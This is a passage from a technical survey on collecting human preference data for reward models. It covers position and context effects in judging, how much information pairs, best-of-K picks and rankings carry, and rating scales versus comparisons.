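To isolate the effect of order, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues served people the same wine in every sample (*Order in Choice*, 2009). They told 142 people that they would taste several local wines, gave them two, three, four or five samples, and asked for their favourite.

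People who tasted several wine samples in sequence tended to prefer the first. About 70% of those who tasted two preferred it, and it also beat the second and third samples in every longer sequence. With four or five samples, the last one also did well, but only among people who knew a lot about wine, about 30% of whom chose it.

Mantonakis and colleagues explain both results with a simple process. The taster compares each new wine with the favourite so far, and the new wine has a 30% chance of taking over. To win, the first wine has to survive every comparison, which happens with probability 0.7 multiplied by itself *K* − 1 times. The last wine only has to win once. For each number of samples, the process gives these shares:

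| Samples | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | | | |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% | | |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% | |
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

Wines in the middle positions do worst because they have to beat an established favourite and then the wines that follow. To fit the data closely, the researchers had to assume that a wine that becomes the favourite late is harder to replace. They think novices showed no preference for the last wine because they became less diligent about comparing the wines. Only 32 to 44 people tasted each sequence length, so the exact share who chose each position is uncertain. But judges use the same "best so far" method to spare their working memory, so a similar pattern could appear when they read answers in order.

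In other tastings, the favoured position varies. Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues examined records of 136 tastings of seven whiskies each and found an advantage for the last whisky (*In the real world, people prefer their last whisky*). Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego found that the judges of *The Great British Bake Off* favour the first dish in blind tastings (*Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, 2025). A developer therefore can't correct for position by subtracting a standard amount from the first answer's score.

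The wines were also identical, which gives position the most room to affect the choice. When the options differ, the effect is much smaller. In *Order matters*, Hu, Domenech and Pessiglione (2020) had people rate foods, films and albums, then showed them three to six of these one at a time and asked for their favourite. The chance that people chose their top-rated item fell by about 1.5 percentage points for each place later it appeared. Hu and colleagues suggest that people value an item slightly more each time they mentally compare it with a new one and prefer it. A favourite that appears early is preferred in more of these comparisons.

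The researchers also varied how easily people could look back at the items. In one version, people could reopen any item with a click, but they did so in only 12% of trials, and the chance of choosing the top-rated item still fell by 2 points per place. In another version, all the items reappeared together before the choice, and the drop was only 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is encouraging for screens that show every answer at once, but with about 30 people per version, the difference between the versions could be due to chance. Four long answers also rarely fit on one screen, and a labeler who has to scroll may behave more like the people who had to click.

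### Tests in AI preference data

Most recent tests of order effects in AI preference data use AI models as judges. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), the model Qwen picked the best of three or four images and chose the first one 44.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% if its choices had been spread evenly. To check for a bias toward the letter A, the researchers then replaced the labels A to D with meaningless codes, and the model chose the first image even more often. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI judges compared pairs of texts in both orders. They chose whichever text came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%.

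These figures don't apply to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes 1,618 human answers to multiple-choice questions with the options in random order. People picked the first of four options 20.9% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected by chance. But those questions were factual, and a person may keep reading to find the right answer. A judge looking for a good enough letter has less reason to keep reading.

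*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tests directly for context effects, using Llama 3 models as judges. A judge ranks answers A, B and C, and then A, B and D. If A beats B in one set and loses to B in the other, the swap of C for D may have changed the preference. A and B keep the same positions in both sets, so order can't explain a reversal. A developer could run the same test with labelers, but would also need to show some of them A, B and C twice, because people contradict themselves even when nothing has changed. Reversals would be evidence of a context effect only if they were more common after the swap than in these repeats. Few published tests of this kind have used human judges of AI answers, so the size of context effects in real RLHF data is largely unknown.

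### What randomizing the order does

The usual defence against position bias is to shuffle the answers for every judgement. No answer then benefits systematically from its place, so the bias becomes noise. But judges still choose by position as often as before, so the answers' scores are closer together than they would be without the bias.

Suppose position alone decides a share *q* of the picks and merit decides the rest. An option that would win with probability *p* on merit is in the favoured position one time in *K*, so it actually wins with probability

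$$P(\text{pick}) = (1-q)\,p + \frac{q}{K}$$

Of the four letters scored earlier, A would win 58% of the time on merit and D 8%. If *q* is 0.4, A wins 45% of the time and D 15%. The letters' ranking stays the same, but a reward model would learn a score gap between A and D of about 1.1 instead of 2.

A value of 0.4 is realistic for some AI judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 sets of results in which AI models had seen every pair of texts in both orders. Position decided 8% to 84% of the items, depending on the set, with a median of 40%. Showing both orders pushed the overall results towards an even split, as the formula predicts, but did not remove the influence of position. The human figure for long texts could be much lower.

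Shuffling also increases the number of judgements a developer needs. When two answers are closely matched and *q* is 0.4, the difference between their win rates shrinks to 60% of its true size, and detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many judgements. If judges rely on position more when the answers are long, the gaps between the scores of long answers will shrink more than the gaps between those of short ones, and shuffling won't correct that. Shuffling is still far better than a fixed order, which would let a developer mistake the advantage of being first for quality.

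### Choice models that allow for context

A developer can use a formula that accounts for the influence of the other options instead of trying to prevent it. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) starts from a psychological theory in which people have stable preferences but perceive them imperfectly. In this theory, a person has a rough sense of each option's overall value and also makes simple comparisons between options, such as "this one is cheaper". Both can be wrong. The person combines them into a best guess of each option's value and picks the option with the highest.

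A decoy can help its target even when the judge is rational. If a judge is unsure how good B is, seeing that B beats another option on every quality is some evidence that B is good.

The calculations are too slow to use directly because they have to cover every impression a person might have had. De Peuter and colleagues trained one neural network to estimate the person's best guesses and another to predict the choice. They also made a version in which the weight of each quality depends on the average of the set, an idea taken from a simpler competing model, the linear context logit. They compared the models on four datasets of human choices. The figures below measure each model's error in predicting choices not used to train it, so lower is better.

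| Choices | Options | Bradley-Terry | Linear context logit | Combined model | Improvement on Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 6.5% |
| Voting districts | 2 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,276 | 4.5% |
| Cars | 6 | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,345 | 0.9% |
| Rental properties | 3 | 103,669 | 100,683 | 99,147 | 4.4% |

The gains are modest, and two of the larger ones, for the hotel and property choices, may overstate the usual benefit, because the researchers who collected those choices designed the sets to provoke context effects. The gain was smallest for the cars, the only collection with more than three options in a set. De Peuter and colleagues think their network had too few different sets of cars to learn from.

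The gain was much larger for the hidden scores than for the predicted choices. In the voting-district study, people judged which of two districts was more compact, and small groups separately ranked larger sets of districts. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the Bradley-Terry scores agreed with these rankings at 0.16, while the psychological model without the shifting weights reached 0.62. A model can therefore predict choices only slightly better and still recover the underlying preferences much better, and recovering those preferences is the purpose of a reward model. But there were only six sets of rankings, and the psychological model also benefited from the researchers' prior assumptions about how people choose.

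This model would be difficult to apply to chatbot answers. It requires each option to be described as a list of measured qualities, such as price and review score, and it works only for sets of a fixed size. De Peuter and colleagues say it could handle answers described this way but would not account for the work of reading and interpreting them.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, studied differences in taste instead, and their result favours showing more than two options. In their model, each answer's value varies from person to person, and these values can be correlated. For example, people who like B may also tend to like B2. They proved that best-of-three picks can reveal these correlations, but pairwise comparisons can't, however many a developer collects.

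The letters to the landlord show why. People split 50/50 on every pair of A, B and B2, just as they would if the three letters were unrelated and equally good. The results differ only when people choose among all three at once. They would pick each unrelated letter a third of the time, but here they pick A half the time.

When Cherapanamjeri and colleagues simulated a population with strongly correlated tastes, a model trained on best-of-three picks predicted people's further choices 79% of the time, while the same model trained on pairs did no better than chance. On real preferences for sushi, jokes and films, best-of-three picks still beat pairs for training this kind of model, but the model improved only slightly on the standard formula. Where everyone had ranked the same kinds of sushi, the model was correct 68% of the time and the standard formula 66%. The researchers derived the three-way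 picks from existing ratings and rankings, so the results leave out any context effects that might arise when people choose among three options on a screen.

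## Choosing how many options to show at once

The main argument for larger sets is that the judge reads the prompt only once, the reason Ziegler and colleagues gave for showing four answers. In their summarization tasks, the prompt was an article or Reddit post of up to 500 tokens, and each summary had at most 75. A labeler therefore read up to 650 tokens to compare two summaries and up to 800 to compare four. At these maximum lengths, the two extra summaries added 23% to the reading.

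The saving is much smaller when the prompt is short. The tenant's question about the deposit has 18 words. If each letter is 180 words long, reading the question with two letters takes 378 words and reading it with four takes 738, nearly twice as many.

### Information per unit of reading

A pick among *K* options has *K* possible outcomes, so it carries at most log₂ *K* bits of information. To compare this with the effort, take the length of one option as the unit of reading. If the prompt is as long as *P* options, the judge reads *P* + *K* units, and the most that a pick can yield per unit is

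$$\frac{\log_2 K}{P + K}$$

| Prompt | K = 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of an option (the tenant's question) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Two options | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 6.7 options (a 500-token post, 75-token summaries) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

When the prompt is as long as two options combined, the yield peaks at four options and is a third higher than for pairs. Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks had roughly these proportions, with excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens and continuations of 24, so four was a good number there. With the long post, the yield peaks at seven options, but five to nine do about equally well. With almost no prompt, three options are best and four are barely better than two.

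The yield peaks because information grows more slowly than reading. Going from two options to four adds one bit, and so does going from four to eight, but the second step adds twice as much text. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the best *K* for any prompt length, as the solution of

$$K(\ln K - 1) = P$$

The calculation assumes that a judge reads everything once and that every option had an equal chance of being best. Judges may take longer than the formula assumes on large sets if they go back to compare passages, or less time if they drop a broken answer after two lines. Near-copies also lower the yield. If two of four answers are practically the same, the pick distinguishes only three outcomes. For a prompt as long as two options, the yield then falls from 0.33 to 0.26, about what a pair would give.

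### Allowing for mistakes

Judges don't always pick the best option, and they probably miss it more often when there are more options to choose from. Let *q* be the share of picks that are right, and suppose that wrong picks fall evenly on the other options. The information in a pick is then

$$\log_2 K - H(q) - (1-q)\log_2(K-1)$$

where

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The first term is the information a perfect pick would carry. The binary entropy, *H*(*q*), subtracts the uncertainty about whether a given pick is right. The last term subtracts the uncertainty about which of the other options was best if the pick is wrong.

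Mistakes greatly reduce the information a choice provides. A pairwise comparison that is right 80% of the time carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, so an error rate of one in five removes nearly three quarters of the information. A pick among four that is right 60% of the time carries 2 − 0.97 − 0.63 = 0.40 bits. That is more per question, but whether it is more per unit of reading depends on the prompt.

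| Prompt | Pair, 80% right | Pick of four, 60% right | Accuracy at which four options match the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of an option | 0.132 | 0.096 | 66% |
| Two options | 0.070 | 0.066 | 61% |
| 6.7 options | 0.032 | 0.037 | 57% |

Pairs win easily for the letters to the landlord, win slightly with the medium prompt, and lose with the long one.

The 80% and 60% are illustrations, not measurements, and the result is sensitive to them. The Plackett-Luce formula gives one way of relating the two. Suppose letter A beats each of three equally good rivals 80% of the time. Its worth is then four times theirs, so in a set of four it wins 4 times out of 7, or 57%. At that accuracy the four-way pick only breaks even with the long prompt and loses with the shorter ones. The 60% in the table therefore assumes a judge who does a little better with four options than the formula would predict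 from pairs. (Agreement between labelers on four-way picks is easier to measure than accuracy, but it is a different quantity.)

### What theorems say about larger sets

Mathematicians have studied the same question by asking how many judgements a learning method needs to reliably find good options. The number depends on whether the judge ranks the whole set or only names a winner.

For full rankings, larger sets help. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, studied a method that receives a new prompt in each round, chooses up to *K* answers to show, and gets back a ranking. They defined the error as the gap in true score between the best answer and the one the trained system would choose. If every question shows *K* answers, then after *T* questions the error is at most about

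$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{K\,T}}$$

where *d* is the number of features the reward model uses to describe an answer. *K* and *T* appear only as a product, so doubling the number of answers per question improves the guarantee as much as doubling the number of questions.

Ranking eight answers to one prompt takes *P* + 8 units of reading, while ranking four answers to each of two prompts takes 2*P* + 8. The guarantee is the same for both, but the larger set saves one reading of a prompt. That is 18 words for the tenant's question, which any rereading would quickly cancel, and up to 500 tokens for the Reddit post.

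The true benefit could be larger. Lee and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee an error much below *d* / (*K*√*T*). If a method could reach that limit, doubling *K* would reduce the error as much as asking four times as many questions. Earlier error bounds grew with *K*, one with its square and two with its cube. They grew because the proofs were too loose to capture the benefit of larger rankings, not because larger rankings hurt learning.

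The result assumes that the score is a weighted sum of known features and that there are enough questions to make a second error term negligible. The method chooses which answers to show, starting with the most uncertain pair and adding others only while the average uncertainty of the set doesn't fall. In tests it did better than choosing the same number of answers at random, so a developer who shows more random answers may gain less.

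Those tests supported the theorem, with errors shrinking as sets grew from two answers to seven in real question-and-answer data and to ten in artificial data. But no people took part. In the tests on real data, the researchers generated the rankings from a reward model's scores, which they treated as the true scores, so the results don't reflect how people get tired or lose track of answers.

### When the judge only names the winner

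Best-of-many feedback gives a weaker result. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, considered a pool of *n* options and a method that shows *K* of them at a time, sees which one wins, and tries to find an option close to the best. In the hardest cases, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Here *ε* is how far from the best the final choice may be, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure. The rate doesn't depend on *K*, so larger sets don't improve it. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reports the same result for ranking the entire pool.

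Saha and Gopalan attribute this to competition. A larger set tests more options at once, but a good option also has more rivals to beat. Suppose option A has a worth of 0.55 and every other option has a worth of 0.45. In a pair, A wins 55% of the time and its rival 45%. In a set of four, A wins 29% of the time and each rival 24%, so a single pick is weak evidence of which option is best.

The theorem ignores constant factors, and a developer with a fixed budget can't. Suppose the developer wants 50 comparisons of A with each of B, C and D. That takes 150 pairwise questions. But if the four options are nearly equal, about 100 four-way picks supply the same evidence, because A or B wins half of them, A or C wins half, and A or D wins half. In general, one pick among *K* closely matched options is worth about

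$$\frac{2(K-1)}{K}$$

pairwise comparisons. This comes to 1.5 for four options and 1.8 for nine, and it never reaches two. After allowing for the reading, four-way picks then tie with pairs when the prompt is as long as two options. With the 500-token post they need 18% less reading for the same evidence, and with the tenant's question 30% more.

Larger sets help more when the best option stands out. In *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Saha and Gopalan (2019) derived a bound on the number of judgements needed. Apart from logarithms and the gaps between options, the bound is proportional to the average worth of the *K* best options, where *K* is the number shown at once and the best option has a worth of 1. If all the options are nearly equal, this average is close to 1 at every set size. For the four letters scored earlier, with worths of 7.39,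 2.72, 1.65 and 1.00 before rescaling, it is 0.68 for pairs and 0.43 for sets of four, a reduction of more than a third. Larger sets are therefore more useful when the answers vary than when they are near-copies.

Saha and Gopalan also showed that if the judge names the top *m* options in order, the number of questions needed can fall by a factor of about *m*. With a full ranking, *m* equals *K*, which matches Lee and colleagues' finding that *K* and the number of questions are interchangeable. The large gain thus comes from the longer reply, and showing more options is useful mainly because it makes a longer reply possible. However, the judge has to do extra work to order the options below the first.

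### Why a ranking of nine isn't 36 comparisons

A ranking of *K* options yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, but a developer who counts each one as a separate judgement will overestimate how much data there is.

One reason is that the results of some comparisons follow from others. If a judge puts A above B and B above C, then A is above C. In a ranking of nine options, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. Thirty-six independent answers could carry 36 bits, but nine options have only 362,880 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits.

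A single mistake in a ranking can also make several pairwise comparisons wrong. Suppose a labeler overlooks the paragraph that makes letter B the best of four and ranks B last. All three pairs that include B are then wrong. In a ranking of nine, the same mistake would make eight pairs wrong. If three labelers had each compared B with a different letter, they would be unlikely to all miss that paragraph.

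The Plackett-Luce model allows a rough estimate of what a ranking is really worth. When the options are closely matched, a full ranking contains as much information about their scores as

$$2\left(K - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} - \dots - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

separate pairwise comparisons. A ranking of four is worth about 3.8 comparisons instead of six, and a ranking of nine about 12 instead of 36. That is still a lot for one question. But the formula covers only random error at each step of the ranking, so a misreading that affects several steps, or a labeler's unusual taste, would lower the figure.

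These dependent pairs caused the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw when they trained InstructGPT's reward model on shuffled pairs. Each answer in a ranking of *K* answers could contribute to *K* − 1 separate updates, or eight for a ranking of nine. The same answers were therefore repeated within a single pass, and the reward models tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once.

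Once they kept each prompt's pairs in one batch, a ranking led to a single update. The reward model scores each answer once, and the training formula averages over the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})}}$$

This also saved computation, because the model no longer had to reprocess an answer for every pair it appeared in. Accuracy on new comparisons improved greatly.

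However, averaging may overcorrect. It gives a ranking of nine options the same total weight as a ranking of four, though by the estimate above the longer one holds about three times as much information. A developer who mixes set sizes could instead weight each ranking by its estimated information.

Splitting rankings into pairs still gives sound evidence about the scores, as long as nobody treats the pairs as independent. Saha and Gopalan proved that under the Plackett-Luce model, among the picks won by either A or B, A's share is on average what it would be in a direct comparison. Lee and colleagues obtained the same main guarantee from pairs as from whole rankings, and in their artificial tests the pairs did slightly better.

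### Do people make more mistakes with more options?

All these theorems assume that the judge's noise stays constant as the set grows. In the Plackett-Luce model, a judge who sees nine options perceives each one as clearly as a judge who sees two. Larger sets still lead to more wrong picks, but only because they contain more options that the judge could mistake for the best one.

Researchers can test this assumption by adding a number, *λ*, that depends on the size of the set:

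$$P(\text{pick } b) = \frac{e^{\lambda_K r_b}}{e^{\lambda_K r_1} + \dots + e^{\lambda_K r_K}}$$

If *λ* falls as *K* rises, choices become more random than the standard formula predicts. For the four letters to the landlord, people choose A 58% of the time when *λ* is 1, but only 41% when it is 0.5.

A small drop in *λ* is enough to cancel the advantage of a best-of-four pick. When options are closely matched, the information in a judgement is proportional to the square of *λ*. At constant noise, a four-way pick gives as much information as 1.5 pairwise comparisons. If *λ* falls to 0.82, it gives only as much as one, and it still takes more reading. A full ranking of four gives as much information as 3.8 comparisons at constant noise, so *λ* would have to fall to about 0.51 to cancel its advantage.

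The best evidence on how *λ* changes comes from economics, where choice experiments ask people to choose between options such as travel routes or environmental policies. Each option is a short list of qualities, usually including a price. DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, found that as they added options, noise first fell and then rose. A common explanation for the fall is matching, which means that people are more likely to find an option that clearly suits them when they have more to choose from. Past some point, the added complexity outweighs this benefit.

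Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, also found that an intermediate number of options worked best. People in their experiment chose most consistently when the survey had six questions with five options each. Five is more than most AI developers show, and this result suggests that pairs don't necessarily produce the most consistent choices.

Other researchers varied several features of the survey at once, to separate the effect of more options from that of longer descriptions or more questions. Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, varied the number of options, the number of qualities describing each option, the number of values each quality could take, the range of those values, and the number of questions. Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller (2015), in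 *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context*, largely followed this approach in an environmental survey and found that all five features affected the noise. People were also more likely to abandon the survey when each question had five options.

But the results conflict. In *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates*, Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues (2010) found that some of the more complex surveys produced less noise, and concluded that people cope adequately with many options. Zhang and Adamowicz (2011) suggested that even going from two options to three can add enough complexity to outweigh the benefit of a closer match to people's preferences.

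Weng, Morrison and colleagues (2017) ran one of the clearer tests in *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*. They asked 1,827 residents of New South Wales about restoring a shrunken wetland. Each person answered eight questions and was randomly assigned to see two, three or four options in each. One option was always to leave the wetland as it was, at no cost. The others offered more wetland, more frequent breeding by waterbirds and more protected species, in return for fewer irrigation jobs and a one-off charge.

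| | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 609 | 622 | 596 |
| Found the information confusing | 11% | 15% | 16% |
| Found it hard to pick | 12% | 17% | 16% |
| Choices to leave things as they were | 47% | 28% | 37% |
| Same, if choices were spread evenly | 50% | 33% | 25% |

More people reported difficulty with three or four options than with two, though most reported none. In line with the pattern of matching and then complexity, people chose the status quo less often when a third option was added, then more often with a fourth, although the extra option should have drawn some people away. In the four-option group, people were also more likely to choose the status quo when the options differed in more ways, which suggests that some of them were avoiding a hard comparison. Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2017), in *Uncovering context-induced status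 quo effects in choice experiments*, found only the first half of the pattern, with people choosing the status quo less often as the number of options increased.

A labeler usually has no status quo option to fall back on. Faced with a hard set of four letters, the labeler may instead guess, pick the first acceptable one or choose by length, and the data won't show that the labeler avoided comparing them.

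The amount people would pay to restore the wetland did not differ significantly between Weng and colleagues' three groups. Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller likewise found that allowing for changes in noise made no significant difference to what people seemed willing to pay. These results are reassuring about bias but reveal little about noise, because willingness to pay is the ratio of the weight people give a benefit to the weight they give its price. Extra noise shrinks both weights equally, so it cancels out. People shown four options may therefore make the same trade-off between birds and dollars but choose less consistently. A reward model would then need more data to learn the same priorities.

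Larger sets may sometimes change what people prioritize. In 2017 Meyerhoff and colleagues reported that people who had four or five options besides the status quo seemed more likely to treat price alone as a sign of quality. If labelers similarly treat length as a sign of quality when a set is large, larger sets will add bias as well as noise.

These experiments can't settle how many AI answers it is best to show at once. A five-line description of a wetland policy takes a few seconds to read, while a letter citing tenancy law takes a minute, so with longer text, complexity probably starts to outweigh matching at a smaller number of options. Economists haven't settled the question for their own surveys either. Vossler and Zawojska (2024), in *Effects of varying the numbers of choice options and choice questions*, registered a new experiment comparing two options with three.

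### Picking a number for a project

When the source text is long and the outputs are short, as with articles and their summaries, four to seven options is a reasonable starting point. For short questions with long answers, two or three options work better by calculation. For cases in between, the differences are small enough that the judges' accuracy matters more than the amount of reading.

A developer can measure the effect of accuracy with a pilot that randomly assigns labelers to sets of two, four or six options. Each group would get the same number of paid hours instead of the same number of questions, so that slow reading counts against the larger sets. The developer would then train a separate reward model on each group's judgements and test all the models on the same new comparisons, made by careful judges with plenty of time. This test includes effects that the formulas omit, such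 as rereading and fatigue. The prompts and answers should come from the real project, since results from 75-token summaries would be weak evidence about legal letters.

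## Choosing between ratings, pairs, picks and rankings

A judge who has read four answers can rate or rank them as well as pick the best. When answers are long, reading them accounts for most of the cost, so a developer who has paid for it may want more than a single pick. The table shows what information each type of reply provides when the four options are closely matched.

| Reply | Pairs in order, out of six | Possible replies | Worth in separate pairwise comparisons | Still unknown |
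|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-many pick | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | The order of the three losers |
| Best-worst choice | 5 | 12 | 3.6 | Which of the middle two is better |
| Full ranking | 6 | 24 | 3.8 | How large the gaps are |

The fourth column comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which assumes that judges order the lower options as carefully as they pick the winner. Under that assumption, naming the worst option as well as the best more than doubles the information, and ordering the middle two adds little. A best-worst choice leaves more pairs unordered as the set grows, because it orders only 2*K* − 3 of the pairs among *K* options. That is all three pairs in a set of three but 15 of the 36 in a set of nine.

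These replies are all comparisons, so they don't show whether any option is good enough to use. A developer deciding whether a language model should give legal advice at all needs to know that, though one who only wants to push the model towards its better answers may not.

### Why OpenAI gave up ratings from 1 to 10

A labeler can use a rating to say whether an answer is good enough, and in the best case a rating carries more information than a pick. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers for scores from 1 to 10 in an early version of their project, and the scores caused several problems.

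Two good labelers often put answers in roughly the same order but gave them different scores. Suppose one labeler would give letter A a 9 and letter B an 8, while a stricter one would give them a 6 and a 5. If the generous labeler rates only B and the strict one rates only A, B will score higher, 8 to 6, even though both labelers prefer A.

The usual correction is to standardize each labeler's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. This works if labelers see a similar mix of answers and their scales differ only by a shift or a stretch. It doesn't work as well if one labeler gives every decent answer a 9 or 10 while another spreads decent answers between 5 and 10.

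Scores also drifted during training because labelers adjusted their standards as they got used to the language model's new answers. A summary that earned a 7 in the first week might earn a 5 in the last, so the average score could stay flat while the summaries improved. Standardizing each week's scores separately would hide the improvement completely, because it sets every week's average to zero. A developer can detect drift by including the same old answers in every batch and checking whether their scores change.

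The scores also made careless labelers harder to catch. If most answers deserve a 7 or an 8, a labeler who types 7 every time without reading will look fairly accurate, but one who picks at random among four options will match a careful judge only about a quarter of the time.

Even a careful person can give the same item different ratings at different times. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), people rated how positive or negative English words and short phrases were on a nine-point scale. When people rated the same term again, between a few minutes and a few days later, they changed their answer 37% of the time. The changes averaged 1.27 points and were more common after longer intervals.

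Comparisons avoid most of these problems. A strict judge is strict with both letters, so the strictness cancels out. But comparisons also lose the absolute standard, so they don't show whether either letter is good.

### Pairs for the order, ratings for the scale

The best recent test of ratings against pairs is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. The experts scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brush technique and composition. They also compared paintings two at a time on the same qualities and could declare a tie. The experts and paintings were the same in both formats, so neither can explain the difference in the results.

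| Measure (1 is the maximum) | Pairs | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the five experts' rankings (Kendall's *W*) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between the rankings of two halves of the group | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Share of high, medium and low trios put in the right order | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Share of pairs an expert orders as the whole group does | 0.787 | 0.694 |

With five experts, the first row corresponds to an average correlation between two experts' rankings of about 0.74 for pairs and 0.62 for ratings. Agreement between experts was higher for pairs than for ratings in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

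The experts made 45,900 pairwise judgements but 3,750 ratings, so the rankings from pairs rest on about 12 times as many decisions. Each expert made roughly 24 comparisons per painting but gave each painting only one score. A five-point scale also forces ties, because at least ten of the 50 paintings in a category must share a score. Zhao and colleagues report that pairs kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equal, which answers the main objection. But a developer who collects one comparison per pair of answers shouldn't expect agreement as high as 0.795.

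Zhao and colleagues then used ratings to supply the absolute scale that the pairs lacked. They chose paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed closely and used these as anchors. A formula converts each painting's score from the comparisons, *q*, into a score between 1 and 5:

$$\hat{s} = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq + b)}}$$

The number *a* sets how far apart the scores are, and *b* moves them all up or down. The researchers fitted both to the anchors. To check the result, they calculated *q* by two methods. The final scores from the two methods differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without.

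The same approach could work for chatbot answers. A developer would collect comparisons for most of the data and have several careful judges rate a small sample against a written standard. The sample would need to include answers to many prompts, because comparisons within one prompt don't show whether its answers are better than another prompt's. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018) also combined scoring with comparison, and the hybrid came closer to the true values than either method alone, with much less work from annotators.

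A less demanding option is to add a yes-or-no question. After picking the best letter, the judge says whether it is good enough to send. If it isn't, none of the four is. After a best-worst choice, the judge can answer the same question about the worst letter, and if that one is good enough, they all are. The developer is left unsure about the middle two only when the best passes and the worst fails. Yes-or-no standards can also drift, but the judge has only one boundary to keep steady instead of nine.

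### When ratings did as well as pairs

Ratings have proved more reliable in machine translation. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected judgements of 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated the translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared them in 400 pairs, with "no preference" as an option. The researchers measured chance-corrected agreement, which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement.

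| | Ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Same, after standardizing each person's ratings | 0.28 | – |
| Agreement of people with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Average ease of the task (10 is very easy) | 4.8 | 5.7 |

People seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing pairs than when giving ratings, although the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they found pairs slightly easier. They didn't agree with each other more often, perhaps because some had steady but different priorities. For example, one person might always forgive clumsy grammar while another never did. Kreutzer and colleagues found that pairs were hardest to judge when both translations had errors and were similar. Ratings were hardest to give when a long sentence had only a few errors, but serious ones.

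The reward model trained on ratings was also better. Its scores had a correlation of magnitude 0.22 with a standard measure of translation errors, compared with 0.13 for the model trained on pairs. Translation systems trained with these reward models improved by 1.1 points for ratings and 0.8 for pairs on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Both reward models were small and learned from very few judgements, and the researchers suspected that both had overfitted. The result is weak evidence about modern language models, but it shows that more consistent individual judges don't guarantee a better reward model.

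In the original study by Kreutzer and colleagues, ratings and pairs produced about equal agreement before standardization when everyone who took part was included. A later summary, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), gives the agreement as 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for pairs. Ratings look clearly more reliable in those figures, but they cover only the most self-consistent people (eight of the 16 raters and five of the 14 who compared pairs).

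### Machine translation's move from ranking to scoring

The organizers of the Conference on Machine Translation, a yearly contest between translation systems, changed formats on a much larger scale. For years they had shown judges five translations of a sentence and asked for a ranking, with ties allowed. Each ranking gave ten pairwise comparisons. Ranking had seemed more reliable because Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues found in 2007 that it produced better agreement than five-point ratings.

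Agreement was still low. In the 2016 contest, two judges of Czech-to-English translations gave the same verdict on 51% of pairs, compared with the 35% expected by chance. The chance-corrected agreement was about 0.24, close to what Kreutzer and colleagues found for both of their formats.

That year the organizers tried direct assessment, in which a judge sees one translation and scores it from 0 to 100. *Direct Assessment* (2016), a presentation at the conference, estimates that each system entered in the contest required about eight hours of ranking. Scoring 500 translations would take about two and a half hours, though some systems might need more. The organizers could also hire crowd workers to score all translations into English, so they needed researchers only for languages in which they couldn't find workers.

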